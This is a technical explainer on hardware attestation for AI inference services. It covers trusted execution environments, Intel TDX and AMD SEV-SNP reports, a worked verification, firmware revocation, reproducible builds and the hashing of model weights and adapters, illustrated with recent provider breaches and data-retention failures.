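# Hardware attestation for AI workloads: attested compute, storage and networking

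## What hardware attestation is and why AI services use it

Hardware attestation lets a computer give a remote party signed proof of which software it has started and how its hardware isolates that software from the rest of the machine. The signing key is stored in the processor or a separate security chip, and the chip's manufacturer certifies the key. Someone who trusts the manufacturer can therefore check the proof without trusting the company that owns or runs the computer. The method began with personal computers and spread to rented cloud servers. AI companies now apply it to machines that run large models, because customers send confidential text to computers they do not own and cannot inspect.

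### What encryption leaves open

Cloud providers routinely encrypt their disks, and prompts normally travel to AI services over TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, but neither measure protects data while the model is running. To compute an answer, the server has to decrypt the prompt and hold it in memory with the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. On an ordinary server, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several customers), an administrator, or an intruder with administrator access can read all of that memory. Fully homomorphic encryption would let a server compute on data without decrypting it, but it is still far too slow to serve large models.

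So the customer has to take the provider's word for what happens to a prompt, and a model owner who rents machines has to do the same for the weights. For prompts, the provider's promise is usually "zero data retention" (ZDR). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this as not retaining prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenRouter, which passes requests from one interface to many inference providers (the companies that run the models), defines ZDR a little more loosely, as no routine storage after processing, with an exception for suspected child sexual abuse material.

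In November 2026 the industrial security company Dragos published a test of how well such promises hold. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026), the company's chief research officer, reported that three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen and ZDR settings had been ignored. From July to November, according to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, the team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and credentials, including keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts, so if a link or key was used, the researchers could tell which prompt a person or program had read.

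Attackers had broken into three hosting providers, and none of them knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, and they tried some of the keys within hours. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that some of the requests stolen from the other two providers carried a zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

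Other leaks did not involve an intruder. On one marketplace, which sends each request to the cheapest reseller, a seller who turned on request logging could read and keep customers' prompts. One Chinese AI lab's systems fetched the links in more than half of the prompts that the researchers sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "zero data retention" (ZDR) or "no data collection". MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, later explained that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically opened some of them. Automated scanning is much less serious than theft, but customers who had asked for no retention could not detect either.

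OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on November 22 that the company had responded by removing three providers and withdrawing ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model). Some of the 125 lost eligibility only as a precaution, so the number is not a count of broken promises. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is now adapting the bait method for continuous use and checking network paths for providers that forward requests to third parties.

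This kind of bait detects a reader only if they try the keys, so a provider could secretly store every prompt, or train a model on the prompts, and still pass the test. Dragos's findings are therefore a lower bound, and they come only after the damage is done. Attestation appeals to AI services because it lets the customer's software check the server before sending anything.

### Who distrusts whom

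Five parties matter in most AI deployments, and each has something to fear from the others:

- The user, who sends prompts, fears that the operator, the model owner or an intruder will read or keep them. Users also have reason to worry about substitution, since a provider could run a cheaper or altered model under the advertised name.
- The model owner, who holds the weights, fears theft whenever those weights sit on somebody else's machines. An owner also worries about users who turn the model to harmful ends.
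- The cloud operator, who owns or runs the machines, fears hostile code from its tenants and blame for leaks of data that its staff could have seen.
- The chip maker fears that somebody will extract a signing key from one of its chips and forge proofs with it. Everyone else depends on the chip maker and has little means of checking its work.
- The auditor, who examines the service on other people's behalf, fears inspecting one system while customers use another. Owners and operators in turn fear what an auditor with full access might leak.

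A company often fills more than one of these roles, and sometimes shares a role with other companies. A request sent through an aggregator may pass through one or two resellers before it reaches the server running the model, and every company along the way can see the whole prompt and response.

The interests also conflict directly, most visibly over data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days as a condition of using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI argues that some serious risks become visible only across many interactions. It was testing a system meant to find such patterns while keeping zero data retention (ZDR) in place, with only a narrowly defined safety signal going back to the company. Attestation could at most let a user confirm which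 policy the server's software carries out, not decide which policy is better.

The threat model for attested AI services usually assumes that a hostile party, possibly the operator, may control the operating system, the hypervisor, the administrators' accounts and the network, but that the chip works as its maker designed it. Attestation cannot stop the operator from switching the machine off. Physical access is a harder problem. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack that combines control of a server with a small device on its memory bus.

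### The protected environment and its fingerprint

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that hardware isolates from the machine's other software, including its operating system and administrators. The processor encrypts the environment's memory and blocks access from outside. A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine, with its own operating system, inside a TEE. Intel's version of this technology is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Confidential VMs suit AI services because an ordinary inference program can run in one with little or no rewriting.

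Isolation is meant to provide confidentiality, meaning that outsiders cannot read what is in the environment, and integrity, meaning that they cannot change its code or data unnoticed. Attestation lets a remote party check that the environment is isolated and find out what it contains. Without attestation, a customer could not tell a real TEE from an ordinary server falsely labeled as one.

The proof starts with a measurement, a cryptographic hash of software or configuration that the machine records before the software runs. A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The machine then produces a signed statement about itself, called evidence, which contains the measurements and facts about the hardware's state,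 such as whether a debugging mode that exposes memory is on. The party checking the evidence first verifies that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the statement is recent, then compares the measurements with the values it expects.

Two incidents from the same month as the Dragos report show what can go wrong around this mechanism. OpenRouter has not named the providers it removed, but Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, writes that one was apparently Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference. The breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attackers also needed a way in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller concludes that "a TEE only helps if it's used" and that proper use should have stopped this theft.

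NEAR AI had the protection turned on, but the software inside it was faulty. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that served its models, and on November 8 could have watched requests as the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. A measurement identifies software but doesn't show whether it has flaws, so someone has to read the code. teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had done so and flagged in August that SGLang's control routes required no password. According to Miller, teemoon missed the two other weaknesses that the attacker combined with that one: a route that could run code, and a bug in NEAR AI's proxy that let outside requests through.

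### Attestation compared with other safeguards

Encryption keeps data from anyone who lacks the key, but it does not show the sender what software holds the key at the other end. A TLS certificate ties a connection to a domain name, and the provider can run any software behind that name.

With secure boot, a machine's firmware runs only software signed by an approved publisher at start-up. Outsiders receive no report of the result, and an old release with known vulnerabilities may pass unless someone has revoked it. Many systems also use attestation, in which the machine records exactly what it started and a remote party uses that record to decide whether to trust it.

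In a compliance audit, an auditor reviews a company's policies, samples its records and interviews its staff, then writes a report that may be months old by the time a customer reads it. Auditors can examine things that no chip measures, such as what support staff copy into their tickets. Attestation covers much less, but it applies to a particular machine at a particular time, and a client program can repeat the check at every connection.

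Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs of computation establish different things. Suppose a model with weights $w$ turns an input $x$ into an output $y$. A cryptographic proof establishes that $y = f_w(x)$ for weights the provider committed to in advance. The person checking it has to trust the mathematics and the checking program, but not any chip. Evidence from a TEE establishes that software with hash $h$ started in an isolated environment on a chip whose key a given manufacturer certified. This implies $y = f_w(x)$ only if that software computes $f_w$, the hardware worked, and nobody subverted the program after it started. But attestation adds little computation to each request, whereas generating a cryptographic proof for a large model takes many times the computation of running it.

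### From security chips to confidential GPUs

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that an industry group standardised for personal computers in the early 2000s, stores hashes of the firmware and operating system as a machine starts, and can sign them for an outsider. It does not isolate the software it measures, which runs in ordinary memory. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), on sale from 2015, added isolation for part of a single program. In early versions, all the isolated parts on a machine shared about 128 megabytes of protected memory, far too little for a modern language model, and developers had to split their programs to fit. AMD protected whole virtual machines, first with memory encryption in 2017 and then with SEV-SNP in 2021, which added stronger protection against a hostile hypervisor. Intel followed with TDX in 2023. However, most of a large model's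 computation runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which stayed outside the protected area until NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its H100 chip, announced in 2022.

Services built on that combination are still a small part of the market. Miller estimates that TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that pass through OpenRouter each day. The largest laboratories are also working on private inference. OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers on designs for it, and OpenAI then said in November 2026 that it was testing it.

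### Compute, storage and networking

To replace a promise such as ZDR with something checkable, an AI service has to support more than one claim. "Attested compute", "attested storage" and "attested networking" are useful labels for the parts, though they are not standardised terms.

Attested compute is the claim that specific work ran in a specific environment. For a user, it might mean that a known inference program, with logging switched off, processed their prompt inside a confidential VM and on a GPU in confidential mode. No one could honestly have made that claim about the Phala server in bypass mode.

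The claim in attested storage is that only such an environment can read or change certain data. The disk holds encrypted data, and a separate service releases the key only to a machine whose evidence passes a policy. This matters most to model owners, because their weights spend far more time on disk than in use. It also matters to users, because a prompt that the server handles correctly in memory can still end up in a log file, as the links did at MiniMax.

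Attested networking is the claim that this connection ends inside a TEE. Miller describes a networking weakness that the security researcher KTibow found at Venice, a reseller of private inference. The protected machine encrypts each answer to a key that arrives with the request, but that key travels in a header outside the encryption, and Venice's server rewrites that header every time. An insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could substitute a different key and read the answers, even though the model ran inside a TEE.

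## From a key in the chip to a decision to trust

Attested compute, storage and networking all depend on the same sequence of steps, which starts with a secret in the chip and ends with a decision whether to trust the machine. Something valuable, such as the key to a model's weights, should be released only if the decision is to trust it.

### The roles and the two message flows

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines terms for these steps. It was published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. The attester is the machine that produces evidence. The verifier checks the evidence and issues an attestation result, which the relying party uses to decide what to do. The verifier relies on an endorser, normally the chip maker, to vouch for the signing key, and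 on a reference value provider to supply the measurements of acceptable software.

The verifier and the relying party each have their own policy. If a verifier finds that a server's firmware is genuine but one version behind, a hospital might refuse to send patient records there, while someone who only wants a poem corrected might go ahead. One program can also fill both roles, as when a chat app checks a server's evidence before sending it a prompt.

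Evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and receives the result, much as an employer contacts a university about an applicant's degree. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier first, receives a signed result, and shows it to any relying party that asks.

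The passport model saves work for a service with many clients, because one result serves them all and each client only has to recognise the verifier's signature. But a result can become outdated before it expires. If a verifier issues a result at noon that is valid for an hour, and the machine's firmware becomes unacceptable at 12:05, clients may keep accepting the machine for another 55 minutes. Birkholz and colleagues therefore have the relying party check that $t_{\text{use}} - t_{\text{result}} < \Delta$, where the relying party's own policy sets the limit $\Delta$.

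*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), also known as RFC 9711, defines a common format for attestation messages. A token is a signed set of named claims, written either as a JSON Web Token (JWT), a text format that web developers use, or as its compact binary equivalent. The simplest example in the paper has five claims: a random number to show that the token is fresh, a device identifier, a manufacturer number, and the software's name and version. One token can contain others, which suits a server whose GPUs produce their own evidence.

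The format can carry both evidence and results, and a verifier may copy a claim from the evidence into its result without checking it. A relying party could then mistake that claim for a verified one. Lundblade and colleagues point out that each relying party has to know the verifier's rules to interpret its results.

### The secret and the signing key

On AMD processors, a small separate processor on the same chip does the signing. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes how the firmware derives the signing key, called the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), from a chip-unique secret and the security version numbers of the firmware components, including the boot loader and the processor's microcode. If the operator updates a component to a new security version, the chip signs with a different key. Firmware can derive the keys for its own version and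 older versions, but not for newer ones.

Intel adds an intermediate step. The security company CENSUS tested TDX with NVIDIA H100 GPUs on Google Cloud. According to its *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), Intel fuses two secrets into each processor and keeps a copy of only one. The Quoting Enclave, a small Intel program that runs on the same machine but outside the confidential VM, derives the attestation key from the other secret. A processor-specific key, the Platform Certification Key (PCK), signs the attestation key, and Intel certifies the PCK.

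The verifier follows these certificates back to the maker. Intel's chain runs from the root certificate through an intermediate authority to the PCK and then the attestation key. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a chain in which a root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the VCEK. AMD generates a separate certificate on request for each combination of chip and firmware versions.

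The verifier must already have the maker's root certificate from a source it trusts. Anyone can create a root certificate with AMD's name on it and sign their own chain, so a root that arrives with the evidence doesn't prove who made the chip. Checking the chain also can't detect that someone has copied a signing key out of a genuine chip, a problem covered in the discussion of physical attacks.

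### Measuring each stage before it runs

A program that measured itself could report a false result, so each stage of start-up measures the next one before handing over control. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the boot loader, and the boot loader measures the operating system's kernel. Nothing measures the read-only code, which is the root of trust, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer for that stage.

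The machine stores the measurements in registers that software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only extend a register, and the hardware or trusted firmware then applies this rule:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $m$ is the new measurement, and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. Wisehart (2026), in *Remote Attestation*, describes the same rule for TPM registers.

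The order of measurements matters because each new register value depends on the previous one. Suppose the register starts at $R_0$ and the machine measures a boot loader $b$ and then a kernel $k$. The register ends at $H(H(R_0 \| b) \| k)$. Measuring them in the opposite order would give $H(H(R_0 \| k) \| b)$, which is a different value. A verifier can therefore tell whether a machine started its security monitor before or after loading a driver, provided that the machine measures both.

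An attacker also cannot remove an entry. Suppose the machine measures a malicious driver $x$ and then runs it, so that the register changes from $R$ to $R' = H(R \| x)$. The attacker now controls the machine through the driver but, without a restart, can change the register only by extending it again. Restoring the old value would require some $m$ for which $H(R' \| m) = R$, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. Restarting the machine resets the register, but the measuring then starts again too.

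A register holds a single string no matter how many items the machine has measured, so the verifier cannot read the history from it. The machine therefore keeps a separate event log. The verifier applies the rule to each log entry and checks that the final value equals the signed one. The log needs no signature of its own because a missing or altered entry produces the wrong final value.

These registers record what the machine measured, usually during start-up, and they do not change when somebody exploits a flaw in a running program. Start-up measurements therefore miss intrusions such as the attack on SGLang at NEAR AI.

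### The reports from Intel and AMD

Intel TDX has one register for the VM's initial contents, MRTD, and four runtime registers that software can extend during and after start-up. AMD SEV-SNP has a single launch measurement. As the hypervisor loads data into the new VM's memory, AMD's firmware adds each piece to a running hash, then fixes the value before the VM starts. To include the kernel in that value, the hypervisor has to load the kernel, or a hash of it that the VM's firmware will enforce, during the launch. Otherwise extra software, such as a virtual TPM, has to record the later stages.

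| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Initial contents of the VM | MRTD | MEASUREMENT |
| Later stages of start-up | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | No registers in the report |
| Field the VM fills in | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes |
| Signer | Quoting Enclave | Firmware on AMD's security processor |
| Signing key | Attestation key, certified by the PCK | VCEK, or a key for the cloud provider |
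| Identity of the chip | Processor-specific PCK certificate | CHIP_ID, unless the host hides it |

The two designs also differ in how the VM obtains its report. A TDX machine first produces a local report, which only software on the same machine can check. The Quoting Enclave then converts it into a signed "quote" that outsiders can check. On AMD's system, the VM sends the security processor a request encrypted with keys the VM received at launch. The hypervisor carries the messages and can block them, but it cannot read them or change them without being detected.

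AMD's chip identifier lets a verifier accept only particular machines, such as those in a building that the verifier's owner controls. Birkholz and colleagues recommend considering this restriction because some attacks require possession of the device. The identifier also lets anyone who sees two reports tell whether they came from the same chip. A cloud provider can instead sign reports with a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which is derived from a seed that AMD keeps for that provider. The provider can also hide the chip identifier.

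Both reports have a 64-byte field that the VM can fill with any data. The signer does not interpret the data, but the signature covers it, which makes the field useful in two ways.

One use of the report field that the VM can fill is to show that the report is recent. The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once, and the VM puts it in the field. If the signed report contains the nonce, the chip must have signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce. A timestamp could also show this, but many TEEs have no trusted clock. The nonce shows only that the signature is recent, so a report signed a second ago may still contain measurements from a start-up three weeks earlier.

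The field can also tie a key to the VM. The VM generates a key pair in its protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in the field. Somebody who has verified the report can then encrypt data to that key, and only software in that VM can decrypt it, as long as the private key stays there. A VM can combine the two uses by computing

$$D = \text{SHA-512}(n \,\|\, pk)$$

from the nonce $n$ and its public key $pk$. The result is exactly 64 bytes long.

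On AMD's system, the host can also request a report about a VM. The firmware then fills the field with zeros, so an operator can't use such a request to get a genuine report that authenticates the operator's own key.

### A worked verification

Suppose a model owner rents an AMD server. The weights are encrypted on the server's disk, and the owner keeps the decryption key on a machine elsewhere. That machine, a simple key broker, acts as verifier and relying party. The VM's launch measurement covers its firmware, kernel and inference program.

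The exchange begins as follows:

1. The hypervisor loads the VM's initial contents, and AMD's firmware computes the launch measurement $M$. The VM starts.
2. The VM generates a key pair and contacts the owner's machine, which replies with a random 32-byte nonce $n$.
3. The VM computes $D$ from $n$ and its public key $pk$, and requests a report containing $D$.
4. The VM sends back the report, $pk$ and the certificates.

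The owner's machine makes six checks. It starts with the certificates and the signature, because until those pass, anybody could have written the rest of the report.

1. **Certificates.** The root matches the copy that the owner already has, each certificate carries a valid signature from the one above it, and AMD has revoked none of them.
2. **Signature.** The VCEK's public key verifies the report's signature, and the chip identifier and firmware versions in the certificate match those in the report. A hypervisor can make AMD's firmware return a report with zeros where the signature should be, and such a report fails here.
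3. **Freshness and key.** The owner's machine computes $\text{SHA-512}(n \| pk)$ from the nonce it sent and the public key it received. The answer equals $D$.
4. **Configuration.** The VM's launch policy forbids debugging, which would let the hypervisor read the VM's memory.
5. **Firmware.** Every security version number is at least the minimum that the owner has set.
6. **Software.** $M$ equals the reference value for the approved image. The next section explains where that value comes from.

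The owner's machine then encrypts the weights key to $pk$ and sends it to the VM. The VM decrypts the key and uses it to decrypt the weights. Garcia-Tobin and Knight write in *Elevating Security with Arm CCA* that producing and verifying a report usually has to take no more than a few milliseconds.

If the operator changes one byte of the kernel, AMD's firmware measures the altered kernel and signs the result, so the report is genuine and passes the first five checks. But the launch measurement differs, so the software check fails. The VM may still run normally, but the weights on its disk remain encrypted. On Intel TDX, if the kernel starts after the VM's firmware, MRTD would still match and a runtime register would differ. CENSUS, which packed the kernel, the initial file system and the start-up options into one image, could predict the register RTMR1 exactly.

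Next, the operator keeps the altered kernel and sends a report that it saved last week, when the VM was running the approved one. The certificates, signature, configuration, firmware versions and measurement are all acceptable, but the freshness check fails because the saved report contains a hash of last week's nonce. Replacing that hash with a new one would invalidate the signature. The same check also fails if somebody intercepts a current report and substitutes a different public key.

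Finally, suppose the server has old firmware with security version 7, but the owner requires version 8. AMD still supplies certificates for version 7, so the certificates and signature pass. The nonce, configuration and VM measurement also pass, and only the firmware check fails. If the operator changes the version in the report to 8, the signature check fails instead.

In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) has the relying party check the signature under the maker's certificates, the measurement and the nonce. Outdated firmware can pass all three checks. Bicakci does add that the strength of the evidence depends on the TEE's implementation, and a verifier applies that caveat by requiring a minimum firmware version.

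### Revocation and recovery after a firmware flaw

If the chip's firmware has a serious flaw, an attacker may control the component that signs the report, and the firmware could then write any version number into it. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that standardised the TPM, singles out flaws that could make a device misreport its own state as a case where attestation can help (*Attestation in the age of AI*, 2026).

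AMD's versioned keys are designed to let an operator keep using a chip after its firmware is compromised. Suppose an attacker takes over firmware with security version 7. That firmware can derive the signing keys for version 7 and earlier, but not for version 8. The operator can then install fixed firmware as version 8, and the attacker can't forge a version 8 report because it must be signed with the version 8 key.

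The repair works only if verifiers also raise their minimum version. Certificates for the old version remain valid after AMD publishes a fix. Each lasts seven years from issue, and AMD's service accepts requests for old version numbers. A verifier that checks certificates and signatures but never updates its minimum would still accept the vulnerable machine years later.

AMD also publishes a list of revoked certificates, which verifiers should no longer accept. The list identifies certificates by issuer and serial number, but every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero, so the list cannot identify an individual chip's certificate. Revoking the intermediate certificate would disqualify every chip that depends on it. To exclude a single chip, a verifier has to keep its own list of chip identifiers.

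Choosing the minimum is complicated because an AMD report contains four sets of version numbers. The *reported* versions determine the signing key, and the host can set them below what it has installed, for example to give customers time to fetch new certificates. The *current* versions are those now running. The *committed* versions are those the host has made permanent, which it can do after trying out new firmware. According to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, committing new firmware blocks a return to the earlier version. The *launch* versions are those that were running when the VM started on the machine or migrated to it. A strict policy sets a minimum for all four. Otherwise, a VM that started under vulnerable firmware and that an attacker altered before an update could look acceptable afterward.

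Some fixes need a new field as well as a new version number. In January 2025 AMD added a flag to the attestation report for the vulnerability CVE-2024-21944, in which two memory addresses could map to the same physical location. The flag shows that the firmware has checked for such addresses since the last reset and found none. A verifier written before that date would ignore the flag.

For this check, Intel's provisioning service lists which combinations of processor and firmware are up to date, and the verifier looks up the machine's status there. The relying party still has to decide what to do about machines that are out of date. Refusing such machines at once may take much of a fleet out of service while operators install the update, but waiting leaves a known vulnerability unpatched.

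Versioned keys protect only against an attacker who cannot reach the secret they are derived from. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports a software-only attack that extracts the root seed of the VCEK on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. An attacker with that seed could also compute the keys for patched versions and make a vulnerable machine look updated, so raising the minimum version would not stop them.

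Updating a vulnerable machine does not secure data that an attacker has already read. If the machine held the key to a model's weights, the attacker may have copied the key and the weights, and the owner should at least encrypt future versions under a new key.

### Who runs the verifier

The chip maker, the cloud operator or the customer can run the verifier, and the choice affects whom the relying party has to trust.

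Intel offers a verification service called Trust Authority. In the CENSUS test, the client sent it a TDX quote and received a signed JWT that listed the measurements, the debugging status, the firmware status and the policies that the machine had matched. The client therefore doesn't have to parse Intel's binary format or look up firmware status. Using the service doesn't add another company to depend on, because the client already relies on Intel for the processor and its certificates, but it adds a system whose software and signing key could fail separately from the chip. If the service goes offline, machines can't obtain new results.

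The client also still has work to do. According to CENSUS, it must check the token's signature, compare the nonce or other values in the token with those it expected, and interpret the firmware status. A client that checks only for a successful reply from the service has not confirmed that the result belongs to its own request.

A cloud operator knows things that the chip maker and the customer do not. Trusted Computing Group mentions the supply chain a device came through and the data centre where staff installed it. A verifier run by the operator can use this information to catch a counterfeit component or a machine in the wrong place. But an operator that wants to read customers' prompts can also make its verifier approve whatever the operator runs. The verifier helps protect the operator's fleet from outsiders, but on its own it does not protect the customer from the operator.

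A partial remedy is for the verifier to produce evidence about itself. Birkholz and colleagues describe how the relying party can check the verifier as it would any other attester before accepting its results. The customer then has to check one machine directly instead of a whole fleet, but somebody still has to make that first check without the operator's help.

A customer who runs the verifier doesn't have to trust anyone else's result. The certificates are public, and CENSUS checked quotes against Intel's public provisioning service as well as through Trust Authority. But the customer then has to maintain the reference values and firmware minimums, and may not notice a bug in the checking code because everything seems to work. Few individual users will do this themselves. Most will rely on an app whose developer chooses the policy.

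If the customer distrusts the operator, the final comparison of measurements and nonce should happen in software that the operator does not control. The customer can still look up firmware status through the chip maker's service and use the operator's records as an extra condition.

### A verifier whose result nothing depends on

Suppose the owner has stored the weights key on the disk of the server with the altered kernel, for convenience. The verifier makes all six checks, finds that the measurement is wrong and writes "failed" in a log. Meanwhile, the VM opens the weights and begins to answer prompts. The altered kernel can copy both the weights and the prompts, as it could on a server without attestation. Trusted Computing Group likewise says that a verifier that only writes to a log nobody reads "will have no effect on system security."

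A log that somebody reads can help an operator find affected machines after an incident, but by then the loss may have happened. Preventing the loss requires withholding something the machine needs when it fails the check, such as the weights key in the worked example. Wisehart describes a company network in which a machine that fails attestation cannot obtain a certificate. If all the other servers require one, the failed machine can start but cannot communicate with them.

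Operators have a financial reason to leave enforcement off. The Trusted Computing Group notes that racks of AI hardware are worth millions and that a single false failure can lead operators to reject a working machine. A large training system may stop if enough of its parts fail attestation. If most failures come from bugs in the attestation software, staff will be tempted to ignore them all.

Clients can undo the protection too. Suppose an app falls back to an ordinary TLS connection when it can't verify a server, so that the user sees no error. An attacker can then get the prompts by blocking the attestation evidence, without having to forge any, because the app will send the prompts anyway.

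## What a software measurement says about a model or an agent

In the worked example, the model owner's last check compared the launch measurement with a reference value for the approved image. A match shows that the machine started software with a particular hash. A customer wants to know whether the service will behave as promised. Inferring that from the hash requires four premises, any of which can be false while the others are true.

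| Premise | How it can fail | Available remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The hash belongs to known source code | Outsiders cannot rebuild the program and get the same hash | Reproducible builds, attested builds, public logs |
| The code does what the operator claims | It contains a flaw or a back door | Reading, testing and auditing the code |
| The measurement covers the configuration and the model | The operator changes the model or its instructions and the hash stays the same | Hashing each of these into the evidence |
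| Nobody has subverted the program since start-up | An attacker exploits a flaw in the running program | Measuring files and execution at runtime |

### Where reference values come from

A hash identifies a program without describing it. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that a verifier can compute the expected hash from source code if the program is open source and its build is reproducible. If the developer publishes only the finished binary, the verifier can hash that. If the developer publishes neither, the verifier has only the hash and must trust the developer about what the program is and what it does.

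A build is reproducible if the same source, compiler and settings always produce the same file, bit for bit. Many ordinary builds aren't reproducible, because compilers may write the date or a folder path into the binary, or process files in the order the disk lists them. A customer who compiles the published source and gets a mismatch can't tell whether a harmless timestamp or a back door caused it.

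*They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 TEE deployments from two cloud marketplaces and a public list of SGX projects. Only 27 came with both source code and a reference value. The team reproduced seven of those from public documentation, and three more after the developers supplied missing details, so about 91% of the 115 were not reproducible. In one case the missing detail was a folder path on the project's build server. The SGX versions of two common server programs, NGINX and MongoDB, could never have been reproduced, because every build generates a new certificate and the measurement covers it.

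The sample differs from today's AI services, since 95 of the deployments used SGX and only three used TDX. Among commercial projects, the team reproduced 4 of 14 on AMD SEV-SNP and 6 of 65 on SGX, a difference that could be due to chance. These results don't support one developer's claim to the team that reproducibility is "virtually impossible to guarantee" with the much larger software stack in a confidential VM.

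The choice of build tools mattered more. Three of seven commercial projects that used tools designed to specify every input exactly, such as Nix or Bazel, were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 whose build system the team could not identify. The work also seems modest, since one company assigned an employee to it for five or six weeks. But only one of the 12 developers interviewed treated reproducibility as a priority, and that developer said customers tend to lose interest once they learn what verification involves.

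An attested build avoids the need to reproduce every program. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a system in which the compiler runs inside a measured confidential VM. The VM lists the source version, the dependencies, the tools and the output's hash in a document, then puts the document's hash in the field of the attestation report that the VM can fill. A verifier then checks one signature and a few hashes. The build VM's image still has to be reproducible, but one image can serve many programs.

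Neither method stops an operator from giving one customer a different reference value from everyone else's. A transparency log, which is a public, append-only list, can expose this. Its entries are hashed into a tree whose root value depends on all of them. The log's operator can prove that each new root extends the previous one, so outsiders can detect a deleted or altered entry. If clients accept only measurements that appear in the log, an operator who builds a malicious version for one target has to publish its hash where researchers can find it. Inclusion in the log doesn't show that software is safe, so somebody has to monitor the entries, and clients have to make sure they all see the same root.

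### Whether the code does what the operator claims

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) states that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity," so even a customer who had rebuilt NEAR AI's copy of SGLang perfectly would have been exposed.

If the code is open, people can read and test it. For closed code, Imamura proposes that the developer run an audit inside a TEE, using two programs that anyone can inspect. The first, a builder, compiles the secret source and signs a certificate containing $(h_S, h_C, m_B)$, where $h_S$ is the hash of the source, $h_C$ the hash of the build settings and $m_B$ the measurement of the finished program. The second, an auditor, examines the same source and signs a certificate containing $h_S$, $h_C$, the audit's settings and its verdict. The verifier checks that both certificates contain the same $h_S$ and $h_C$, and that $m_B$ equals the measurement of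 the running server. The verifier then knows that the server's program was built from source code that received this verdict, without having seen the source or the program.

Imamura's prototype ran a syntax check and Bandit, a scanner for common security mistakes in Python, inside an SGX environment. It produced the audit certificate but did not carry out the whole chain against a running service. The value of the verdict also depends on the audit, since passing a test on random inputs shows only that those inputs caused no failure. A developer could run several audits and present only the most favorable one, so Imamura recommends that the relying party specify the audit.

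Closed firmware is harder to check. A confidential VM relies on firmware in the processor, and if the vendor keeps the source secret, a customer can check only that the version or hash matches the vendor's announcement, so a back door in an official release would pass. The vendor could run an attested audit of its firmware, but if the audit ran on the vendor's own chips, the certificate would depend on the firmware being audited. Running the audit on another company's chips would avoid this problem, but the customer would have to trust both companies.

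### Which model is answering

The launch measurement usually covers the server program but not the model's weights, which the program later loads from disk. To cover the weights too, the measured server can hash them as it loads them and add the hash to a runtime register or the report field. The verifier can trust this hash because it has already checked the code that computed it. The system in *KNOX* (2026) hashes the weights once per run and each input and output as they occur, so that a signed record ties every answer to a particular model.

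The hash of a base model can stay the same while the model's behaviour changes. Operators often customise a model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In the common LoRA method, the server replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 16, then $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. An adapter of that size could make a model favour a sponsor's products. If the server hashes only $W$, the evidence looks the same with or without it.

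A single sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions the operator puts before the user's text, can have a similar effect. Decoding settings also matter. They control how randomly the model picks each word and how long its answers can be, so an operator could save money by cutting answers short.

The remedy is to hash these as well. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a server that hashes the base model and adapter together at start-up, then signs a record that binds this hash to the system prompt, the inputs and the output. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) deals with an adapter whose owner wants to keep it secret. In its design, the user and the adapter's owner each verify the same TDX machine before the user releases the prompt and the owner releases the adapter's key. Their approvals apply to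 the base model and adapter actually in memory. This matters because a carelessly written server might hash a file on disk and read it again after the operator has swapped it.

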